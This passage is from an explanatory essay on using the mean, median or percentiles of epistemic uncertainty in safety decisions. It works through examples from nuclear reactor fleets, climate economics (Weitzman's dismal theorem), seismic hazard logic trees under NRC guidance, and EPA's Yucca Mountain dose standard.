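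### What medians and percentiles leave out

In the example of the flawed plant, if the flaw made an accident certain, the mean would rise to 49% while the median would still be zero. But if the analyst became 51% sure of the flaw instead of 49%, the median would jump from zero to 20%, while the mean would rise only from 9.8% to 10.2%.

Upper percentiles have the same defect further into the tail. If someone's credence that the risk is 0.5 rises from 4% to 6%, and the rest of their credence is on zero risk, the 95th percentile jumps from 0 to 0.5, while the mean rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. Many real epistemic distributions are smoother than this, but an analyst should expect a lumpy one when her main doubt is whether a model or a safety argument is right.

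Climate change is a practical case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, calls outcomes with a probability of 5% or less "extremely unlikely". According to Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, such outcomes account for around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change. He points out that a car crash or a premature death in any given year is also "extremely unlikely" by this definition, and people take precautions against both.

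Medians also cause trouble when an analyst combines hazards. Suppose she assesses ten hazards and, for each, has 10% credence that it causes disasters at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and 90% credence that it is harmless. The mean for each is 1 in 10,000 and the median is zero. The table compares the sum of the ten separate estimates with the correct estimate for the total, in disasters per 1,000 years.

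| Estimate | Sum of the ten separate estimates | Total, if the hazards are independent | Total, if all ten are real or none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The means add up correctly whether or not the hazards are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A regulator who compared each hazard's median with a safety goal would pass all ten, even though there is a 65% chance that at least one is real if they are independent. Adding the 95th percentiles gives too high a total for these ten hazards if they are independent, but it can also give too low a total. With twenty such independent hazards at 4% credence each, every hazard's 95th percentile is zero, while the 95th percentile of the total is 2 per 1,000 years.

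### A thousand reactor-years with one unknown frequency

The mean is the right probability for one event, but it can give wrong answers about several events that share the same uncertainty. Suppose 100 reactors of one design run for ten years, giving 1,000 reactor-years, and all have the same unknown accident frequency. The analyst has 90% credence that the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and 10% credence that it is 1 in 100. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, which correctly gives an expected number of accidents of about 1.

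If she puts the mean into the formula for at least one accident, 1 − exp(−λT), she gets about 64%. This is far too high. She should apply the formula to each frequency separately and then average:

- at 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − exp(−0.01), or 1%
- at 1 in 100 per year, it is 1 − exp(−10), or almost 100%
- the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%

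The expected number of accidents is still 1 because they come in clusters. There is a 90% chance of a design that will almost certainly have none and a 10% chance of one that will have about ten. For the same reason, using the mean greatly understates the chance of a run of accidents. It gives a 0.4% chance of five or more, when the correct figure is 9.7%.

Howard's general rule is that the probability of a given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the epistemic distribution, which are the averages of the unknown chance φ, of φ², and so on up to φⁿ. The mean is enough only when n is 1. The two pumps with one uncertain failure rate are a case where n is 2. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, describe the same effect in structural engineering, where shared lack of knowledge makes otherwise random failures statistically dependent.

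The dependence also means that experience at one reactor is evidence about the others. A single accident would raise the analyst's credence in the higher frequency from 10% to 99%, and the probability of an accident in the next reactor-year from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Howard works through a nuclear example that illustrates the same point. A run of 300 reactor-years without an accident would lower the mean to about 6.5 in 100,000.

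An operator who can act on such evidence faces a different risk from one who cannot. If the whole fleet would close permanently after its first accident, the expected number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.11. Howard's argument for the mean is explicitly about decisions someone must make without further information.

### Risk aversion and later revisions

A regulator may consider ten accidents more than ten times as bad as one, much as the NRC's advisers in 1980 gave extra weight to deaths in a single large accident. Suppose the loss equals the square of the number of accidents. In the fleet example, an analyst who assumes the mean frequency gets an expected loss of 2. Averaging the loss over both frequencies gives the correct figure, 11.

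Risk aversion is therefore a good reason to average the loss instead of the frequency, but not to use a percentile. Using the 95th percentile of the frequency, 1 in 100 per year, would give an expected loss of 110, which is ten times too high. If the credence in the higher frequency were 4% instead of 10%, the correct expected loss would be 4.4, but the percentile would give 0.01.

The National Academies panel identified another limit, drawing on a 1995 study by Veneziano. If the mean hazard is likely to stay the same over the life of a project, decisions should depend only on today's mean. If new research may change the mean, decisions should also depend on how much it could change. In the panel's example, an owner must pay for an expensive retrofit if the estimated hazard later rises above a regulatory limit, but gains little if it falls.

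Suppose an owner could strengthen a building now for $20 million or later for $500 million, and there is a 10% chance that new studies will push the mean over the limit. Waiting has an expected cost of $50 million, so it is better to strengthen the building now, even though today's mean is acceptable. This conclusion still comes from comparing expected costs, but the owner would not reach it by comparing today's mean with the limit. It depends on how much of the uncertainty new studies may resolve in time, which can be small even when the epistemic distribution is wide. The panel thought that forecasting future changes in the mean would take too elaborate an analysis, even for critical facilities. As an imperfect substitute, it suggested showing the decision-maker each expert's estimate of the mean hazard.

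### Ambiguity aversion

Savage's conditions describe consistent choices, but many people do not choose that way. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. They therefore seem to think that red and black each have less than an even chance in the second urn, which would make the two probabilities add up to less than 1. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

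If a proven reactor has an accident frequency known to be 1 in 10,000 per year, and a novel one has a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 with a very wide spread, then by Howard's argument the risk of an accident next year is the same for both. Yet many regulators would prefer the proven one. Heal and Millner (2017) defend this kind of preference in decisions about climate change and biodiversity loss. They argue that the uncertainty there is so far-reaching that expected utility may miss important features of how people feel about it, and that a richer theory should let people express a lack of confidence in their information.

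One reply is that much of the preference for the proven reactor has ordinary causes that expected utility can include. A fleet of the novel design could have a run of accidents, and its supplier may know something that the regulator does not. A weaker reply is that the unknown urn can be made as good as the known one, which is true of urns but not of reactors. A player who tosses a coin to choose between red and black has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, but nobody can toss a coin to decide whether an accident counts as a win or a loss.

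Even a regulator who accepts ambiguity aversion has little reason to adopt an upper percentile. Formal models of it give extra weight to the worse possibilities. A simple version squares each possible risk, averages the squares and takes the square root. With 4% credence in a risk of 0.5 and the rest in zero, this gives 10%. The mean is 2% and the 95th percentile is zero, so the percentile moves the estimate in the wrong direction. (Some rules for ambiguity-averse choice do without a single distribution altogether, such as worst-case and minimax-regret rules.)

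### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) suggested that a separate principle of ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary, because ordinary expected utility can produce extreme aversion to a poorly understood catastrophe. His main result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns society's future consumption C after climate damage, measured as a multiple of today's consumption.

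An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Weitzman uses a standard formula for this value, the marginal utility, which is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, a society reduced to 1% of today's consumption would value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do now. The expected value of marginal utility determines how much people today should give up to provide for the future.

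If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve of known width, the expectation is finite, because extremely low consumption is improbable enough. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data. When Weitzman allows for the error in that estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. Further out in the bad tail, the probability falls only as a power of the distance, while the marginal utility rises exponentially. The expectation is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data.

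Weitzman kept the expectation finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value that society places on its own survival. With η = 2, valuing survival at 100 times annual consumption per head implies a floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times implies about 0.1%. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up at the floor then adds about 10 to expected marginal utility in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, compared with a marginal utility of 1 today. The theorem is that the expectation grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises, whatever the amount of data. The policy answer can therefore depend mainly on that value, which nobody knows how to choose.

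Weitzman guessed, crudely by his own admission, that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He argued that analysts should not ignore tail probabilities just because they are speculative, since the more speculative they are, the more they add to the expected loss.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, distinguishes critics who argue that the theorem may be irrelevant to the cost-benefit analysis of climate policy from those who reject the fat tails. McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, traces the infinite result to a mathematical curiosity, a pricing formula that has no defined value for a t distribution.

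The economist William Nordhaus made both of the objections that Millner describes, and also questioned the utility function. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows with a simplified model that fat tails alone are not enough to make expected utility infinite. In the model, as consumption c approaches zero, its probability density shrinks like c^k and the disutility grows like c^(1−α), where α corresponds to Weitzman's η. Expected utility is finite if 2 + k − α is above zero, which is true for k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 but not for k = 1 and α = 3.5. The theorem therefore needs very fat tails, very strong risk aversion, or a sufficient mixture of the two.

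He added that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. For climate change, he argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on warming, though a fairly high one. He also found that the distribution of historical collapses in consumption did not have fat enough tails to produce the infinite result.

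Weitzman had anticipated part of this. He wrote in 2009 that limiting utility or truncating the distribution easily removes the infinity, but that the answer is then a large number that depends on where the analyst put the limit. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. His views and Nordhaus's were closer than their dispute suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

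The theorem is much less of a problem for safety goals. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the mean of an epistemic distribution over a probability is finite, however wide the distribution. The expected number of deaths is also finite if the number of people at risk is limited. The expected loss can be infinite only if an analyst assigns an unlimited loss to the disaster.

### Tiny credences in extreme outcomes

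Nordhaus illustrated the implications of unlimited losses with an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the probability of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thought this unrealistic and proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. If society valued avoiding the collision at, say, $1 quintillion (a million trillion), the $10 trillion would be worth spending only if the probability were above 1 in 100,000.

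Some of the problem remains even when the loss is finite. Suppose a safety goal is 1 in a million, and a critic describes a mechanism that would make disaster 10% likely. An analyst who gives the mechanism a credence of 1 in 10,000 has to add 1 in 100,000 to her mean, which is ten times the goal. Anyone who can think of such a mechanism could apparently block a project this way.

Ignoring any possibility with a credence below some cut-off is a flawed remedy, because what gets ignored depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. An analyst could split a mechanism with a credence of 1 in 1,000 into a hundred variants at 1 in 100,000 each, and a cut-off between the two figures would then remove all of them. Many separate small credences can also add up to a substantial risk, as with the twenty hazards at 4% each.

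The mean does not automatically favour caution, because the analyst has to treat both sides of the decision alike. Cancelling a project or deflecting an asteroid may also carry a small chance of disaster, which the calculation has to include. A minority view can also strongly affect the mean without being very unlikely. Few people would ignore a 5% chance that a bridge had a serious design fault, and in an invented example from the draft forum post *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a pessimistic model with 5% credence accounts for most of a 5.7% mean probability of AI catastrophe.

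In practice, the mean is hard to estimate because people cannot judge very small credences accurately. In the example of the critic's mechanism, an analyst might defend a credence of 1 in a million as easily as one of 1 in 10,000. The mechanism adds ten times the safety goal to the mean at 1 in 10,000, but only a tenth of the goal at 1 in a million. The mean is still the right quantity for the decision, but comparing it with the goal does little to settle the decision until someone finds evidence to narrow that range.

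## Earthquake hazard at nuclear sites: mean against percentile curves

Earthquake analysts put explicit weights on rival models, including models that few of them believe. Every large study of a nuclear site therefore raises the question of how much a minority view should affect the result. In 2005 specialists argued in print over whether engineers should design for the mean hazard or for a percentile. In 2007 new US nuclear guidance used a mean where the older guidance had used a median.

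### From a logic tree to a family of curves

A seismic hazard study estimates a hazard curve, which shows how often per year the ground at a site will shake harder than each given level. Engineers measure shaking as an acceleration, in units of gravity (g). To calculate the curve, the analyst needs a model of where and how often earthquakes start, and a formula that predicts the shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. Earthquake catalogues are short and recordings of strong shaking are scarce, so several models and several formulas are usually defensible.

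Analysts organise these alternatives in a logic tree, a method that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed in 1984. Each fork represents an open question, such as the angle of a fault, and each branch represents a possible answer. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. A path through the tree takes one branch at every fork and produces one hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. According to *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for the hazard program OpenQuake, the software can calculate every path if there are at most a few tens of them, and otherwise samples paths at random in proportion to their weights.

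Here is an invented tree with two forks. Earthquakes near the site are either infrequent (weight 0.7) or frequent (0.3), and the ground transmits shaking either normally (0.9) or unusually well (0.1). The table gives how many times per 100,000 years shaking exceeds each level.

| Path or curve | Weight | Above 0.1 g | Above 0.3 g | Above 0.6 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent, normal | 0.63 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
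| Frequent, normal | 0.27 | 150 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Infrequent, strong shaking | 0.07 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Frequent, strong shaking | 0.03 | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| Median curve | | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 84th percentile curve | | 150 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 95th percentile curve | | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Mean curve | | 127 | 9.8 | 1.7 |

To find a percentile at one level of shaking, the analyst sorts the frequencies in that column from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches 50%, 84% or 95%. Seismologists often use the 84th percentile because it lies one standard deviation above the middle of a bell curve. The mean is the weighted average of the frequencies. Repeating these calculations at every level of shaking gives the mean and percentile curves. In a real tree with many paths, a percentile curve usually follows different models at different levels.

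An engineer then picks an annual frequency and reads off the shaking to design for. At 5 in 100,000 per year, this tree gives 0.30 g on the median curve, about 0.34 g on the 84th percentile curve and about 0.39 g on the mean curve.

### Why the mean climbs through the percentiles

The mean in the table lies between the median and the 84th percentile at 0.1 g, but above the 84th percentile at 0.3 g and 0.6 g. The two paths with strong shaking have only 10% of the weight but contribute 18% of the mean at 0.1 g, 47% at 0.3 g and 69% at 0.6 g. Models that give roughly similar estimates for common shaking can differ by a factor of 20 for rare shaking, and an average is sensitive to the highest values.

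The mean also climbs when no single branch is extreme. Suppose the models' predictions of the shaking at a given frequency follow a lognormal distribution, and let σ be the standard deviation of its logarithm. Let k be the slope of the hazard curve, so that doubling the shaking divides its frequency by 2^k. An error in the shaking then becomes an error k times as large, on a logarithmic scale, in the frequency. It follows that:

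- mean frequency = median frequency × exp(k²σ²/2), at a given level of shaking
- shaking on the mean curve = shaking on the median curve × exp(kσ²/2), at a given frequency
- percentile of the mean = Φ(kσ/2)

Hazard curves usually steepen towards stronger shaking, so the mean moves to a higher percentile even if σ stays the same. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, collected thirty site studies, nearly all for nuclear facilities. They found σ mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with no clear trend from shaking expected every 475 years to shaking expected every 100,000 years. The slopes ranged from about 1.5 to 3.5. With σ at 0.45, the formulas give:

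| Slope k | Percentile of the mean | Mean frequency / median frequency | Shaking on the mean curve / shaking on the median curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63rd | 1.3 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | 71st | 1.9 | 1.29 |
| 3.5 | 78th | 3.5 | 1.43 |

The ratios in the last column agree with the studies, where the shaking on the mean curve is generally 1.0 to 1.5 times that on the median curve. At a slope of 3.5, the mean reaches the 84th percentile if σ is about 0.57. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the mean curve is often close to the median for frequent shaking and near a higher percentile, such as the 84th, for very rare shaking.

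### Similar medians and very different means

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The engineer Allin Cornell compared the results in 1992. The two teams' median curves for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's curves were more widely spread, so its means were much higher. Cornell suggested estimating the mean for a doubtful study by multiplying its median by the mean-to-median ratio from studies whose spread was better founded.

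The table shows how much the spread matters at real sites. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas calculated the values of σ for shaking with a return period of 10,000 years. The other measures are derived from these values, assuming a lognormal distribution and a slope of 2. The median shaking at each site is set to 1.

| Site and study | σ | 84th percentile of shaking | 95th percentile of shaking | Shaking on the mean curve | Mean frequency / median frequency |
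|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krško, Slovenia, 2005 (peak acceleration) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada, 1996 (one-second shaking) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Yucca Mountain, 2001 (one-second shaking) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Vogtle, Georgia, Livermore study (peak acceleration) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

At Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository, the uncertainty grew between the preliminary 1996 study and the 2001 study, which reported a four-year project with many experts. More work can therefore raise the mean just because the analysts consider more possibilities, and an owner who pays for a thorough study may have to design for stronger shaking. At Vogtle, however, a later study (2014) found much less uncertainty than Livermore had.

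In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee responded to the dispute over the eastern US plants with guidelines that define four levels of study, from a small team working alone (level 1) to many interacting teams of experts (level 4). In the thirty studies, the level had little effect on the average spread. Studies that did not follow the guidelines varied more from one to another, though two outliers account for much of the difference. Following the guidelines may therefore make the mean depend less on which team the owner hires, but the evidence is weak.

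### The 2005 exchange over means and percentiles

Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in *Earthquake Spectra* in 2005 for choosing a percentile. In the same journal that year, Roger Musson opposed percentiles, also called fractiles, in *Against fractiles*, and McGuire, Cornell and Toro defended the mean in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. McGuire and his colleagues argued that the mean is always preferable when a decision-maker needs a single hazard curve, because it agrees with modern interpretations of probability and has precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

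*Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014) cites Abrahamson and Bommer's observation that the mean curve is highly sensitive to the most severe alternatives in the logic tree. In the invented tree, for example, if the experts raise the weight on strong shaking from 10% to 15%, the mean frequency of exceeding 0.6 g rises from 1.7 to 2.2 per 100,000 years, while the 84th percentile stays at 0.75. But if they raise the weight to 17%, the 84th percentile jumps to 10, while the mean rises only to 2.4.

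If a severe branch has too much influence on the mean, it seems better to examine the physics behind it than to adopt a curve that is less sensitive to it. At Hanford in Washington State, σ for peak acceleration is about 0.8 on very hard rock but about 0.45 on the softer deposits above it, probably because soft soil absorbs much of the motion under strong shaking, which limits the highest predictions. This limit lowers the mean, and other engineers can check its physical basis.

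The disagreement also concerned what the weights mean. The expected-utility argument for the mean requires the weights to be probabilities, so the branches must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that real logic trees can meet either condition. Two ground-motion formulas that share most of their data are hardly mutually exclusive, and nobody can list every possible model. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* goes further and concludes that analysts often cannot express the uncertainty meaningfully as probabilities, because a complete test of a hazard model would take thousands of years of data and historical catalogues often cover only a few centuries.

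Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answered that no model is true, but some are better than others. He treats a weight as the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Since only one model can be the best, the branches exclude one another. This reply meets the formal objection, but the best model on a list may still be badly wrong. The mean is therefore the analyst's probability of strong shaking only if she would accept the frequencies of whichever model proved best.

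Percentiles use the same weights as the mean, so doubts about the weights are not a reason to prefer percentiles. If 84% of the weight does not represent 84% confidence, a designer who uses the 84th percentile curve cannot claim 84% confidence. Someone who rejects the weights altogether needs a rule that does not use them.

The best argument for a percentile is that it lets the regulator choose openly how cautious to be. If she asks for the 84th percentile, she has specified the confidence she wants, whereas the confidence that comes with the mean depends on how widely the experts disagree. But a regulator who uses the mean can also choose how cautious to be by setting the frequency, for example by designing for shaking with a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year instead of 1 in 10,000. Using the mean is more coherent if her safety goals already limit mean risk, because the mean risk from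 earthquakes can be added correctly to the mean risks from fires and pipe breaks.

Bommer and Scherbaum also suggested that, for a chosen return period, it might be more rational to average the shaking that the branches predict than to average the frequencies. With σ at 0.45 and a slope of 2.5, the average shaking is 1.11 times the median, compared with 1.29 times on the mean curve. Averaging the shaking reduces the influence of severe branches, but the design shaking no longer has the chosen mean frequency.

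The two sides disagreed about which curve to take from a logic tree, but they agreed on much else, including how to build one. The same year, Abrahamson, Bommer, Musson, Toro and others wrote *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (2005), which rebutted criticism of PEGASOS, a level 4 study of four Swiss nuclear sites.

### From a median to a mean in US nuclear guidance

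The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.165 of 1997 based its reference probability on medians from 29 sites in the central and eastern United States with fairly recent plant designs. For each site, the staff found the median annual probability of shaking stronger than the plant's safe shutdown earthquake, the shaking that its essential equipment must survive. The reference probability was the median of these 29 values, usually given as 1 in 100,000 per year. A new plant had to withstand the shaking that its site's median hazard curve gave at that probability.

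The purpose was to make new plants about as conservative as recently licensed ones. Medians suited this purpose because the Livermore and Electric Power Research Institute studies roughly agreed on them. But the result measured past practice and did not show how often an earthquake would damage a plant.

Regulatory Guide 1.208, NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), starts from damage instead. Its target is a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for the onset of significant inelastic deformation, the point at which a structure or component begins to deform permanently to a significant extent. This happens before outright failure. The method comes from a 2005 standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers, and the designer applies it at each vibration frequency of interest:

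- From the mean hazard curve, read the shaking exceeded with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the stronger shaking exceeded with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.
- Divide the second by the first to get the ratio A.
- Multiply the first by a design factor, which is 0.6 × A^0.8 or 1, whichever is larger. If A is above 4.2, use 45% of the second value instead.

For A = 2 the factor is 1.04, and for A = 4 it is 1.82. The designer needs this factor because a plant is stronger than its design level. The NRC assumes that its other design rules keep the chance of unacceptable performance below about 1% at the design shaking and below about 10% at one and a half times that level. If a lognormal curve passes through these two points, the median strength is about 2.5 times the design level. Shaking above that level is much more likely where the hazard curve is flat. Combining this strength curve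 with the hazard gives a damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 per year for both A = 2 and A = 4. Without the factor, it would be about 2.7 in 100,000 per year for A = 4.

The damage frequency is a weighted sum of points on the hazard curve, so the mean curve gives the mean damage frequency directly, provided that uncertainty about the hazard is independent of uncertainty about the plant's strength. A median curve does not generally give the median damage frequency. The staff did not cite this advantage of the mean as a reason for the change. NRC cited newer models and methods, and the aim of about the same performance at different sites. The old approach made only the probability of the shaking consistent across sites.

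The new rule changed the frequency as well as replacing the median with the mean, so it was not always stricter. With a slope of 2, and shaking measured relative to its level at a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the new rule requires a design level of about 1.5. The older rule requires about 2.6 if σ is 0.45, but only 1.4 if σ is 0.9, as in Livermore's study of Vogtle. The median rule was therefore more lenient where the experts were least certain. When commenters on the draft asked about the older method, NRC replied that it would continue to accept Regulatory Guide 1.165 as an alternative.

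### Which curve engineers use now

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas wrote in May 2026 that designers of critical facilities use either the mean or the 84th percentile hazard curve. The US nuclear method uses the mean, though applicants must also report the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentile curves. Under British guidance from 2014, nuclear operators should treat natural hazards conservatively at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. "Conservatively" could mean using the mean curve or a percentile curve above it.

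For ordinary buildings, the US national hazard maps that Douglas and colleagues reviewed in 2014 gave only mean results, although they were based on large logic trees. The current US building standard, ASCE 7-22, caps design shaking near major faults, and the cap must be at least the 84th percentile of the shaking from a magnitude 8.0 earthquake about 12.5 km away. That percentile describes chance variation in the shaking from one specified earthquake, not confidence in the hazard estimate. Bradley (2025), in *Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits*, objects that such a cap is neither a worst case nor a level with a known chance of being exceeded, and supports New Zealand's decision to leave it out of a 2024 draft standard.

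For most nuclear sites, the 84th percentile curve is more cautious than the mean curve. With σ at 0.45 and a slope of 2.5, it requires a design for shaking about 22% stronger. The mean curve becomes the more cautious one when the slope times σ exceeds 2. At Vogtle, Livermore's σ for one-second shaking was about 1.2, so with a slope of 2 the mean curve would give 4.2 times the median shaking and the 84th percentile curve 3.3 times.

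## Nuclear waste repositories: EPA's change from median to mean dose

A nuclear waste repository has to withstand earthquakes, corrosion, volcanic activity and a wetter climate for far longer than any reactor operates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation limits for the repository proposed at Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The Energy Department has to show that the repository would meet them, and the NRC decides whether it has done so. In 2005 EPA proposed to compare the median projected dose in the distant future with a limit of 350 millirem per year. In 2008 it adopted the mean instead, with a limit of 100 millirem per year. By a widely cited estimate, Americans receive an average of 300 millirem per year from natural sources.

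### A court ruling and a million years

Congress required EPA to base its Yucca Mountain standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 an Academy committee advised testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, provided that the geology was still stable then. The committee expected the geology to stay stable for about a million years and found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years. EPA's 2001 standard (40 CFR 197) nevertheless applied its limit of 15 millirem per year for only 10,000 years. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off.

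EPA responded with a proposed rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005), and then a final one, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). Both kept the original limit for the early period and added another for the later one:

| Time after closure | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
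|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | Mean dose, 15 millirem per year | Mean dose, 15 millirem per year |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | Median dose, 350 millirem per year | Mean dose, 100 millirem per year |

By EPA's conversion factor, a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer is about 9 in a million at a dose of 15 millirem per year, 60 in a million at 100 millirem, and 200 in a million at 350 millirem.

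The Energy Department uses simulations to estimate the dose to a hypothetical person who lives where exposure would be high, in the way people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley live now. Each run draws new values for uncertain inputs such as corrosion rates, so the spread of results is mainly epistemic and does not show how doses would differ between residents.

### Why EPA proposed the median

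EPA favored the median mainly because a few extreme simulations could dominate the mean. Some very unlikely combinations of inputs produce very high doses. Suppose 99 simulations give 50 millirem per year and one gives 30,000. The median is 50, but the mean is about 350, and the single high result accounts for 86% of it. The agency wanted a measure of "central tendency", close to where most of the results lay.

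This is an accurate description of the mean but a weak argument against using it. If the 1% weight on the extreme simulation is right, that simulation accounts for 86% of the expected harm. The agency's better argument was that modellers tend to add pessimistic assumptions when they are unsure, which could inflate the highest results. If the extreme dose in the example should have been 3,000 instead of 30,000, the correct mean would be about 80, while the median would still be 50. But the median does not correct for pessimistic assumptions that affect every simulation, and it is unaffected by extreme doses even when modellers have underestimated them. It would be better to correct the assumptions.

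The agency also considered a test based on percentiles. At most 10% of simulations could exceed an upper limit, such as 350 millirem, and at least 10% had to be at or below 15 millirem. EPA rejected this partly because it could not justify one set of cut-offs over another, and partly because the test could favour the worse of two repositories. Its example involved two sets of 100 simulations, which can be filled in with specific doses:

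- In the first set, 11 simulations give 360 millirem, 80 give 50 and 9 give 15. The mean is 81, but the repository fails.
- In the second, 10 simulations give 500 millirem, 80 give 200 and 10 give 15. The mean is 212, but the repository passes.

Like the percentile test, the median ignores the size of the highest doses. EPA saw this as a drawback of the percentile test but an advantage of the median.

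EPA could also exclude far-fetched scenarios while keeping the mean. Both versions of the rule let the Energy Department leave out events with a probability below 1 in 100 million per year, or about a 1% chance over a million years. Some commenters wanted a cut-off a hundred times lower, or none at all, because a low probability already limits how much an event adds to the mean. EPA replied that this would allow pure speculation, since an event with a probability of 1 in 10 billion per year might not have happened once in the history of the Earth. The cut-off probably has little effect on the mean unless the excluded events are extremely harmful or numerous. A single event with a 1% chance can add 100 millirem per year to the mean only if it causes a dose of at least 10,000 millirem per year.

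### Uncertainty about when the dose arrives

The median can also fail to reflect a dose whose timing is uncertain. EPA refers to a "peak mean dose", the highest value that the average over the simulations reaches in any year. Suppose a repository has ten equally credible histories, each with a dose of 1,000 millirem per year during a different tenth of the million years and no dose the rest of the time. In any year, only one history produces a dose, so the median is always zero, although every history includes 100,000 years at 1,000 millirem per year. The mean is 100 in every year, and the 95th percentile is 1,000.

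The mean correctly measures the risk to a person living in a particular year, who has a 10% chance of receiving 1,000 millirem. But the resulting mean dose of 100 millirem just meets the 2008 limit, even though some generations are certain to receive ten times as much. If the analyst learned when the dose would arrive, the peak mean would rise to 1,000 millirem and the repository would fail to meet the limit. To protect the worst-off generation, whichever one that is, a regulator would have to average the highest dose from each simulation instead.

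### The comments and EPA's reversal

Many commenters objected to the median because, according to EPA, they considered it too lax, likely to discount high-exposure scenarios, and contrary to the Academy committee's advice. In *2005 NV comments on Proposed 40 CFR 197* (2005), the State of Nevada called the use of medians and means "statistical gerrymandering" and asked for the 15 millirem limit to apply up to the time of the largest releases. Others objected to the proposed limit of 350 millirem. IEER, an environmental research group, pointed out in its press release *EPA Proposed Rule on Repository for High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2005) that this was three and a half times the most that US rules allowed the public to receive from any non-medical human activity.

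EPA's explanation for adopting the mean was short and mainly legal. The Academy committee had recommended comparing mean values with the standard, and the law required EPA to follow the committee's recommendations. The agency concluded that using the mean at all times was "straightforward and clearly consistent" with that advice. It did not say that it had been wrong to worry about extreme simulations, so the reversal is not strong evidence that it had accepted the decision-theoretic case for the mean.

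EPA gave separate reasons for lowering the limit. It had based the old limit of 350 millirem on the difference between estimates of natural radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado, so that people near the repository would receive about as much total radiation as people in Colorado do now. Commenters questioned the idea and the data, especially on radon in mobile homes, where about 90% of the valley's residents live. EPA instead adopted the limit of 100 millirem per year that international bodies recommend for the public's exposure to all man-made sources, apart from medicine, work and accidents. An apparent draft of the final rule combines the mean with the old limit, so EPA may have chosen the mean before it lowered the limit.

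The agency still thought that uncertainty justified some leniency, so the 2008 rule sets a limit for the later period that is more than six times the limit for the earlier one. This is clearer than using the median because anyone can see how much more radiation the rule allows. The NRC must also examine the data and assumptions behind the projections, as well as the mean, before it decides whether there is a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply.

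### Which rules the projected doses would have met

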